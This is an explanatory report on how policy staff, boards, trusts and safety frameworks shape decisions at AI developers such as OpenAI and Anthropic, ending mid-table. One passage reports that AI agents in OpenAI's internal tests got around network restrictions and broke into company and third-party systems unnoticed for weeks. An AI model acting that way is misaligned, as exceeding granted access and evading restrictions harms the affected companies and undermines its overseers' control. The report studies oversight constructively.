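# How In-House Policy Teams Affect the Governance of AI Developers

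## What in-house policy staff do and whom they report to

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, that train large AI models and sell or release them. Their in-house policy staff work on public policy, policy research, rules for customers or the company's own governance. These employees draft much of what the company tells governments and much of what it promises about its own conduct.

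The board of directors oversees a company and normally appoints its chief executive. Executives run the company from day to day, and policy staff usually report to one of them. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. A decision right is recognised authority to approve, delay, stop or reverse a given kind of decision. An employee whom the company must consult but may overrule does not have a decision right.

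Public policy work, such as drafting a reply to a government consultation, is aimed at governments and legislation. Internal governance means the rules, bodies and reporting lines that determine who makes which decisions inside the company and who can check or reverse them. Staff work on internal governance when, for example, they draft the rule on who must approve a model's release.

### Four kinds of policy staff

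Companies use the word "policy" for very different jobs, so sorting staff by what they produce is more useful than sorting them by job title.

Government affairs staff meet with officials and write briefings, consultation responses and suggested changes to bills. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that OpenAI had hired three such staff to work on US state policy. Jessica Schumer took the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan state policy on cyber defence. OpenAI was hiring people who already knew the legislators in both parties. Schumer had served in the Obama administration and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York, while Harvill-Childs had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House.

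Policy research staff produce studies, forecasts and proposals. A large example is the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body that began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder. Anthropic formed it from three existing teams, which test the limits of its models, study how people use them and track their economic effects. Its founding hires include Anton Korinek, an economist, and Matt Botvinick, who leads work on AI and the rule of law. Unlike a university, the Institute has access to information that only a developer has. But Anthropic also employs the researchers, which can create a conflict of interest when their findings are unwelcome to the company.

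Usage policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with a model and help work out how to apply them. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that it analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, so the figure is rough. It does suggest that staff have to write rules that catch a few abuses without blocking the far larger number of ordinary political questions.

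The fourth kind of staff work on how the company governs its own risk decisions. They draft the safety framework, the procedure for approving a model and the papers that executives or the board use to make decisions. Much of this work never leaves the company, so outsiders find it the hardest to assess. One person can do several of these jobs, particularly in a small team.

### Lawyers, safety researchers and lobbyists

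News reports often confuse policy staff with several other groups that work close to them. Company lawyers advise on what the law requires and defend the company against lawsuits. Policy staff deal more with what the law or the company's own rules ought to be. People do move between the two kinds of work. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's previous top lawyer was moving to a role coordinating with international governments.

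Safety researchers test models and develop methods to make them behave as intended. Policy staff depend on their results, but the two groups can be in different parts of the company. At OpenAI, the safety teams belong to the research organisation. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, since July.

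Hired lobbyists work for outside firms and are paid to argue a client's case to officials. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, counted $660,000 in payments from OpenAI to four such firms in the first half of 2026. Some lobbyists are instead employees of the developer, and they belong with the government affairs staff.

Staff who sell to governments can also be mistaken for policy staff. FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work* describes a job concerned with how governments adopt the company's technology. Carlson will meet many of the same officials as the policy team, but for her they will be customers.

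### How large corporate policy teams are

There is little systematic evidence on the size of policy teams in any industry. Hall and Sun (2026) present their study, *Investing in Political Expertise*, as the first to measure it. The study covers US companies in general, not AI developers specifically, but it gives a rough idea of how large policy teams are.

The two Stanford researchers started with the job histories of roughly 100 million workers, which the data firm Revelio Labs had gathered from public LinkedIn profiles. They kept job titles containing words such as "policy", "public affair" or "government", then removed those with words such as "engineer" or "tax policy". This left 1.56 million possible policy positions, many of which were not policy jobs. A government contract manager, for instance, does not usually do policy work.

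To correct for this, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classify job advertisements as policy jobs or not. It classified 91% of those with "public policy" in the title as policy jobs, but only 43% of the broader group matched by the word "policy" alone. To check these results, the researchers classified 500 advertisements by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 95.8% of them. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each position was a policy job, based on industry, company size and year. The estimated headcount is the sum of these probabilities, so ten positions with a probability of 0.4 together add four to the count.

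The result was about 250,000 policy workers in the United States. For lobbyists, in-house and external, Hall and Sun used the disclosure reports that companies and lobbying firms file with the US Senate. Their abstract describes policy teams as very roughly 13 times larger than lobbying teams on average. The averages in the text are much closer together:

| What Hall and Sun count | Policy workers | Lobbyists | Ratio |
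|---|---|---|---|
| Total, with compliance staff | 258,722 | 12,923 | 20 to 1 |
| Total, without compliance staff | 167,417 | 12,923 | 13 to 1 |
| Average Fortune 100 company | 52 | 18 | 3 to 1 |
| Average company in the full panel | 1.5 | 0.68 | 2 to 1 |

The "13 times" is therefore a ratio of totals, and it leaves out staff whose work is regulatory compliance. Hall and Sun do not reconcile it with the averages. The two ratios would match if both measures covered the same companies over the same period and counted people in the same way, so the measures must differ in at least one of these respects. The panel's roughly 10,000 companies, at 1.5 policy workers each, would employ about 15,000, far fewer than 167,417. The totals may include everyone who held a policy job at any point in the study period, while the averages count only those in post at a given time. The totals may also draw on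 more companies. Three to one is the safer figure for how a large company staffs itself at any one time.

The two groups also have different backgrounds. In the study's main comparison, fewer than 2% of policy workers had worked in US state and national government, against nearly 70% of lobbyists. The figures in the appendix are 4.2% and 49%, and the difference is again unexplained. Either way the gap is wide, and it fits the study's interpretation that companies hire lobbyists for their connections and policy staff for analysis. Policy and lobbying teams also tend to grow together within a company, which suggests that neither replaces the other.

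These findings may not apply to AI developers. Hall and Sun could not observe what policy workers do or how much time they spend on politics. They used another language model to sort the job advertisements by function. About 42% were for regulatory compliance, 16% for advocacy with policymakers and 15% for policy research. None of the categories corresponds to governing a company's own risk decisions.

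Usage policy staff are largely missing as well. The keyword filter drops any job title containing "product policy", and the instructions to GPT-4 exclude jobs that set content policy. Yet one of the paper's examples of policy work is a YouTube job writing child safety rules. The same method could miss many of the relevant people at an AI developer, where rules for customers and decisions about risk are a large part of the policy work.

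### One mandate in detail: OpenAI's Strategic Futures team

A team's mandate, rather than its headcount, is the best starting point for understanding what it may decide. OpenAI's Strategic Futures team has an unusually broad mandate. The team's head is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who took the job in July 2026 to see from the inside how a developer governs itself. He described the mandate before he started, in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

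The team is meant to be small and "high-agency". "High-agency" suggests that the team can choose its own projects, but it does not give the team authority over anyone else's. A small team will also need other departments for data, legal advice and technical knowledge.

Ball's team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, so it is outside both Global Affairs, which handles government affairs, and the research organisation, which includes the safety teams. Ball can therefore disagree with either without contradicting his own superior. But he has no authority over them, and his influence will depend largely on how much of his advice Kwon takes.

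The team's task is "shaping frontier AI policy", which means proposing and arguing for policy on the most capable models. The published mandate gives it no authority to approve a model, delay a release or veto a position on a bill. This is consistent with Kwon's description in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, where he welcomed Ball as someone to "pressure-test and shape our thinking".

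The subjects are catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help build better AI systems), effects on the labour market, and relations between developers, governments and society. Some of these are questions for legislators, but OpenAI itself decides others, such as how far to let AI systems run its research.

Under the next line of the mandate, the team works both on public proposals, such as legislation, and on the lab's internal governance. The practical case for combining the two is that people who know how the company makes decisions can propose laws that would work in practice. The risk is that they come to favour laws that require little more than the company already does.

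The mandate then lists the groups the team will work with: technical staff, the Preparedness team (which deals with severe risks from OpenAI's models), the lawyers, policy staff from National Security and Global Affairs, and the executive leadership. The team is thus promised access to these groups, but the list does not specify what happens when one of them disagrees with the team or withholds information from it.

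Ball kept the right to publish his own views without OpenAI's approval, even when they differ from the company's. He named exceptions, including litigation, future products and confidential plans. The right does not automatically extend to his staff. The exceptions cover much of what someone working on internal governance would learn, so he is likely to be freer to criticise a bill than an unannounced release.

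The team's first publication mostly concerns the public half of the mandate. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) introduces a blog on how a free society should adapt to AI that could concentrate power in a few hands, with papers, videos and podcasts also planned. According to a notice at the top, posts give their authors' views and not OpenAI's positions. The post has little on governance inside the company, but it is weak evidence about how the team spends its time, because advice on internal decisions would normally stay private.

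### Where policy staff sit

Reporting lines at these companies change often. OpenAI created a new policy team in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026) reported that the company also dissolved a team with a related purpose that year. The description below is current as of early December 2026.

At OpenAI, Chris Lehane leads the main policy team as chief global affairs officer. He began as a consultant and replaced Anna Makanju as head of global policy in August 2024 (Lapowsky, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*). Lehane also ran communications for most of 2026. Jill Hazelbaker is now taking over that job, joining from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer. At some companies that title covers government relations, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, mentions only communications, so it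 is unclear whether any policy staff will move. Dean Ball was still head of Strategic Futures in late October, when The Harvard Crimson covered one of his lectures in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Anthropic separates research from advocacy more clearly. In March it launched the Institute and expanded a separate Public Policy team, which advocates the company's positions on matters such as transparency and export controls. In August it added a chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported that he gave up a seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. He moved from overseeing the company to working for its management.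 The March announcement predates his post, so it does not show whether the Public Policy team now reports to him.

| Company | Team | Main work | Head | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Global Affairs | Government affairs | Chris Lehane | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Strategic Futures | Policy research, internal governance | Dean Ball | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer |
| OpenAI | Communications | Public communication | Jill Hazelbaker | Greg Brockman, president |
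| Anthropic | Global affairs | Government relations | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Daniela Amodei, president |
| Anthropic | Public Policy | Government affairs | Sarah Heck | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute | Policy research | Jack Clark | Unconfirmed |

Hall and Sun estimate an average of about 126 policy workers and 64 lobbyists at Meta. These figures cover the whole company, including its social networks, and do not show how many people work on AI or to whom they report. The policy posts and reporting lines at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cannot be inferred from those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and need to be checked for each company. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Microsoft sells many products besides AI, so the people who speak to governments about AI may work with the model developers or elsewhere in the group.

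## Mapping who can approve, delay or stop a decision

Reporting lines show whose advice an executive hears first, but not who can approve or block a model. At some developers, one person approves a release, a committee can block it, and a third body can dismiss the committee. A decision map sets out these powers on one page, so that advisers can see whom to persuade and outsiders can distinguish real checks from nominal ones.

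### How to draw the map

The map is a table with one row for each decision. Seven steps fill it in.

1. List the decisions that matter. Five cover most of the risk: starting a large training run, using a new model inside the company, releasing it, selling it on special terms, and amending the rules that govern the other four.
2. Name who signs. Write down a person or a post, because nobody can question a department afterwards.
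3. Name who must be consulted, and whether they see the case before or after the decision.
4. Name who can veto the decision, and note separately anyone who can only delay it.
5. Record what information reaches the signer and the veto holder, and who prepares it.
6. Find out who can remove the veto holder, then who can remove that person, and continue until the chain ends.
7. Record whether anyone has used the veto, when, and what happened next.

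Most entries come from the safety framework, committee charters, the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding legal document) and, for a listed company, its filings with the securities regulator. The verbs in these documents need close reading because a committee that "reviews" releases may have no right to decide on them, unlike one that "approves" them. Noting what happens when nobody acts also helps. If a model ships unless a committee objects by Friday, a committee too busy to consider it by then loses its chance to stop the release.

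The list in the first step can easily be too short. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It proposes also recording earlier choices, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. An adviser who appears only in the release row may become involved only after the important choices have been made.

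The example below fills in that row for a highly capable model at two companies. The entries on who signs are based on OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework and Anthropic's May 2025 one, so anyone using the map should check them against the current texts.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
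| Who must hear of it first? | Safety Advisory Group | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who can veto? | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; company board | Board; in some cases the Trust |
| What information reaches them? | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports; briefings for the Trust |
| Who can remove the veto holders? | Foundation board | The Trust for four directors; mainly the founders for three |
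| Has anyone used the veto? | Not public | Not public |

### OpenAI: a foundation above the company

OpenAI's structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation on terms negotiated with two state attorneys general. Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept roughly a quarter of the shares and, more importantly, the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

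The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board, has the strongest veto. Under the October terms, it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own safety framework would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholder returns.

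The staff-level body, the Safety Advisory Group, is much weaker. It reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members. The group has only a right to be consulted, so its influence depends on how awkward it would be to overrule its written advice.

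These formal checks are serious, but they have some weak points. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The committee also depends on what staff notice and pass on, so it cannot halt something they have not yet understood. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and another company's. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

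Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee has ever used its veto or how often, if at all, it objects in private. When the Associated Press asked Kolter about the veto in November 2025, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

The terms may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. This is a prediction, but a decision to modify the agreement would belong in the last row of the map, which covers amendments to the rules.

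### Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to balance public interests against profit but makes them accountable only to shareholders. To address this, Anthropic created a trust of people with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

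The Trust now elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes and the company itself said when OpenAI's crisis first prompted the question. But a board normally can, so four directors elected by the Trust could in principle do so together, unless the company's bylaws require more votes. They would be using their own judgement, since directors owe their duties to the company and do not take orders from whoever elected them.

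The Trust took a long time to reach this position. Under an earlier charter, examined in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the phase-in of the Trust's board seats was to finish in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By mid-2024 the company had raised $7 billion in a single year, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Yet Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has noted. The board may have made its determination late, or the Trust may have been slow to fill its seats. The first possibility is more worrying, because the board would have controlled the timing of a check on its own power.

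#### The responsible scaling officer and the Trust's newer powers

Executives hold day-to-day authority. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer jointly decide whether the company may go ahead with a model. They must share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before proceeding. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, took over as responsible scaling officer in October 2024. As a co-founder, he is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but he also helps run the company and has a large stake in its success, so both approvals come from within management.

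In 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust a more direct role. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The Trust can therefore veto a decision in cases where the company might argue that others will build the same thing anyway. In April Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the Trust.

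These newer approval and review powers are less secure than the right to elect directors, which is in the company's charter, because they are in the company's own policy, which it can rewrite. Under the 2025 text, the board only had to consult the Trust before approving amendments. The current text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Its governance section is the first thing to check before relying on any of these powers.

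#### What the share-listing documents add

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) notes that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. The founders decide by majority how to use the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of them can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

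The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can do so if the employees vote with them. Employees get a class of shares that votes only on special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Fortune had earlier reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. Overruling the Trust would take an open, organised effort that the founders would have to explain to staff, customers and regulators, so the Trust probably has more independence in routine disagreements than these rules suggest.

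The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Nasdaq rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because a single holder, the Trust, elects most of the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The Trust's control was meant to check management, but it has also helped give management a part in nominating directors.

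Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are suited to technical questions, and sees the Trust as serving good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, fits that view, although Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Trustees with Bernanke's background can judge whether a process was sound, but they would need independent technical advice to do the same for a dangerous-capability test.

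### Developers under a parent company or a founder

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and has no outside shareholders or trust of its own. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, internal councils of Google and Google DeepMind review responses to dangerous capabilities. Executives can create, overrule or dissolve such councils. The executives answer to Alphabet's board, and the board answers to Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares carry just over half the votes.

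The chain of approval is shorter at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls roughly 60% of the votes. Other shareholders can propose policies at the annual meeting but cannot pass one against his wishes. Their votes did not bring about Meta's August 2026 agreement on children's safety. The Straits Times recalls that the company resisted shareholder activists on the issue for years before agreeing to pay up to $18 billion to resolve it.

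xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Musk's extra votes generally lapse if he transfers the shares, according to amuseonx, in *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, an opinion newsletter that approves of the arrangement. No rival can therefore buy that control from him. Supporters argue that such structures let a founder take a long view, and a controlling founder who wanted to delay a risky model could certainly do so without fearing dismissal. For the decision map, though, the removal column ends with the person who signs.

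### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The map so far shows formal rights. OpenAI's board tested how much power such rights carry in practice when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023.

The directors had the power to remove Altman. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and gave few details.

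Pressure from Microsoft, employees and investors undid the board's decision without a court ruling. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and to any staff who wished to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of these employees held valuable equity, as TIME notes, and a sale of their shares was in preparation. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left in charge of a company that had few employees and had alienated its main supplier of computing power. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

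Toner gave her fullest public account in an interview on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board could not do its job because Altman withheld or distorted information. According to her, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also argued that staff had been led to believe the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction. In an article for The Economist that month, she and McCauley concluded more broadly that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments have to regulate.

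The new board defended a different account. It had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and it faulted the old board for acting hastily, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis and oversaw the review, relied on its findings when they replied to Toner and McCauley.

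These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Toner complained mainly about what the board was told, which is compatible with a breakdown of trust. Directors may still have received unreliable information about safety even if no particular product was found to be unsafe. But the criticism of how the board acted is hard to dismiss. Because the board gave no detailed reasons, employees were left to judge by what they knew, which was that their chief executive was popular and their shares were valuable. The dispute over Altman's candour remains open because both sides had their reputations at stake and OpenAI never published the full report.

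The crisis suggests an eighth question for the map: who could make a veto too damaging to uphold? This is usually employees, suppliers of computing power, large customers or investors. The holder of a veto can prepare for pressure from them by keeping a written record, taking legal advice early, having a credible replacement ready and explaining the decision the day it is made.

The question applies to Anthropic too. Its general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen there. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company about the design of the Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening. Her view is the more convincing one now that Trust-appointed directors hold a majority on a board that can remove the chief executive. *Maybe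 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, draws the opposite worry from the crisis, that a body can have rights on paper but little power in practice.

### DeepMind's attempt to win autonomy from Google

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to act but lacked support, while DeepMind's founders had standing with their parent company but no legal right to make it share control.

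Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. For years afterwards, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. One idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In April 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks.

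Google had understandable reasons to oppose a separate legal structure for DeepMind. It had bought DeepMind, covered years of heavy losses and supplied the computing power, and a separate structure would have weakened its claim on the results. Oversight stayed with review bodies inside the group, where Google's executives had a large say. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, which tied DeepMind even more closely to the parent company.

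The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Afterwards they could ask or threaten to leave, but Google could wait. The practical lesson for an adviser is that new checks are easiest to win when the company needs something from the people asking for them, such as at a merger, a funding round or a share listing.

### The "who can say no" test

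Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to check whether a map describes real control. They define control to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and that they answer for failing to do so. A right to warn, audit or publish does not meet this definition.

They put three questions to any developer:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
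- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A valid answer must name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. This last requirement is the most demanding, because an answer that doesn't mention past vetoes fails.

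Based on public information, OpenAI and Anthropic pass only part of this test. Both have a responsible executive and a dated arrangement, but neither has published a count of decisions that changed after an internal challenge or shown that its veto works. The second question is harder to score. According to the paper, no developer has described anyone outside the company who can stop a decision. The committee of OpenAI's foundation is a partial exception because the foundation is legally separate from the company it controls, but the two share directors, which weakens the case for counting the committee as external.

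For the third question, developers would publish how long each model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule on what must be finished before the next step. A widening gap between building time and checking time would be a warning sign, though it wouldn't prove danger.

The paper's first proposal is for a developer to publish a governance map and its decision records, which it could do on its own without slowing down or waiting for a law. Outsiders would gain the power to stop a training run or a release only later, first through a contract and then through legislation.

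There are good objections, several of which the paper raises. A published map shows opponents where to apply pressure. Naming individuals may push them towards the decision that is easiest to defend, which is not always the best one. A count of stops can also mislead, because a company may record few either when its staff fix problems early or when nobody dares to object. The paper discloses that three of its authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. It relies on theory and fifty historical examples, from referees to bank supervisors, and reports no trial at an AI developer. Its test is still useful to an adviser, because it takes little effort to apply and a vague answer is easy to spot.

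### The case for an internal audit function

Someone has to check that the map matches practice. Large companies usually give this job to internal auditors, who examine how well the organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board. Reporting to the board matters because an executive who receives a critical report can suppress it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers commission outside tests of their models and obtain security certificates, but there is little evidence that anyone independent checks their wider governance or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers another reason to address this gap, because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, though they can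 choose how.

Auditors could test a model and its safeguards, check the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, or examine who makes decisions and on what information. The third kind of audit is the cheapest, because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, and its findings stay valid longest. An auditor could take the decision map, pick several recent releases and ask for records of who signed off on each one, what they had read and which objections had reached them before they signed.

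Such an audit can still miss technical failures. Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017, had documented risk registers and procedures, yet its staff left known software flaws unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend combining the levels.

A formal audit can take weeks, and much of the burden falls on the safety and engineering staff whose work it is meant to protect. Annual audits also can't keep up with changes to models, since major releases came about every 110 days by the paper's figures. The paper suggests yearly audits for governance, more frequent audits for fast-changing model safeguards, and, after an incident, a quick review lasting six to eight weeks. This is sensible, though a short review gives weaker assurance.

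A useful audit may require access to security systems, code and unreleased models, and each outsider with access adds to the risk of a leak. The paper favours an audit chief inside the company who brings in specialists and limits what they see. This makes the check less direct. When METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

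**Dependence on management.** In-house auditors work for the company they examine, so outsiders may see their audits as self-assessment. Hiring an outside firm helps less than it seems to, because the firm may want the next contract or hope to sell other services. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company. Having auditors report to the board helps only if the board is independent. It would help more at Anthropic, where the Trust elects a majority of the board, than at a company whose founder controls the votes.

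Auditors also lack a veto, and their report may arrive after the training run or release it covers. They can improve the information column of the map and show a board that executives ignored its rules last time. Audits are probably worthwhile at a company whose board already has the power to act. At other companies, even a careful report may go to people who have no reason to use it.

### What a policy adviser can achieve in each structure

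At OpenAI, the adviser's best chance to influence decisions is to change how cases reach the foundation's committee. The Strategic Futures team, for example, could propose that certain findings go to the committee automatically, with any dissent from the Safety Advisory Group attached. Once adopted, the rule would apply without the chief executive having to agree each time. Without it, an adviser can only try to persuade the executive who signs off on the decision.

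Anthropic gives policy advisers more ways to influence its governance, and the most valuable involve drafting. The Trust's approval is required only when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, so whoever defines that phrase helps determine when the Trust has a veto. An adviser who wants a lasting check should try to move the approval requirement from the policy into the charter, which is harder to change. Drafting also lets an adviser who thinks the checks are excessive narrow the definition, and few people outside the company would see the draft.

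Google DeepMind's advisers have no independent body to appeal to, but they can shape the criteria that the internal councils apply. Google's lawyers and compliance staff may support them, because a failure by one unit puts the whole group at risk. Advisers can realistically obtain better evidence, a delay for further tests or a stricter condition on release. They cannot realistically change who holds ultimate control, since even DeepMind's founders were unable to do so.

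At Meta and xAI, influencing a decision depends on persuading each company's founder and the few people he trusts. Arguments about legal exposure, large customers or the loss of key researchers are likely to be more persuasive than appeals to procedure. A persuaded founder can impose a safeguard across the company in a day, without waiting for a committee, but can remove it just as quickly if someone else changes his mind.

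## Writing a safety framework that binds the company

At most large developers, the safety framework determines which models must go before senior executives, a board or a trust, and with what evidence. The people who draft it can therefore influence later decisions without having the authority to make them. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

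### Who wrote the first frameworks

The idea for these frameworks came from outside the companies. In September 2023 ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluation group that became METR later that year, proposed that each developer adopt a "responsible scaling policy". The developer would state which dangerous abilities it could handle with its existing protections, and stop scaling up its models if tests found abilities beyond that point. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, but ARC Evals had already been discussing the idea with companies by then.

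OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It had assigned the work to its Preparedness team, a technical group then led by MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 in an announcement credited to Anca Dragan, who led safety research; Helen King, who led work on responsibility; and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led work on governance.

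Dafoe's byline on the announcement suggests that governance staff contributed to Google DeepMind's framework, but it does not show who drafted which clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and gives policy staff no formal role of their own. Judging by the kind of work they do, policy staff probably draft and negotiate much of the wording, but there is little public evidence of whether they tightened or loosened any particular clause.

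Anthropic's policy may also have led other developers to write their own. Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among the policy's successes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and OpenAI's framework followed within three months. But ARC Evals was promoting the same idea, the British government asked developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to publish frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later.

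### Eight choices in the drafting

One document can contain both firm and loose wording. The clauses below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026. The RSO is the responsible scaling officer, and the LTBT is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against the theft of models and their misuse for weapons.

| Choice | Firmer clause | Looser clause | What the looser clause permits |
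|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Threat models "will, at a minimum, include" four named ones | "For now, our evaluations will focus specifically on AI R&D" | Not testing for faster weapons or robotics research |
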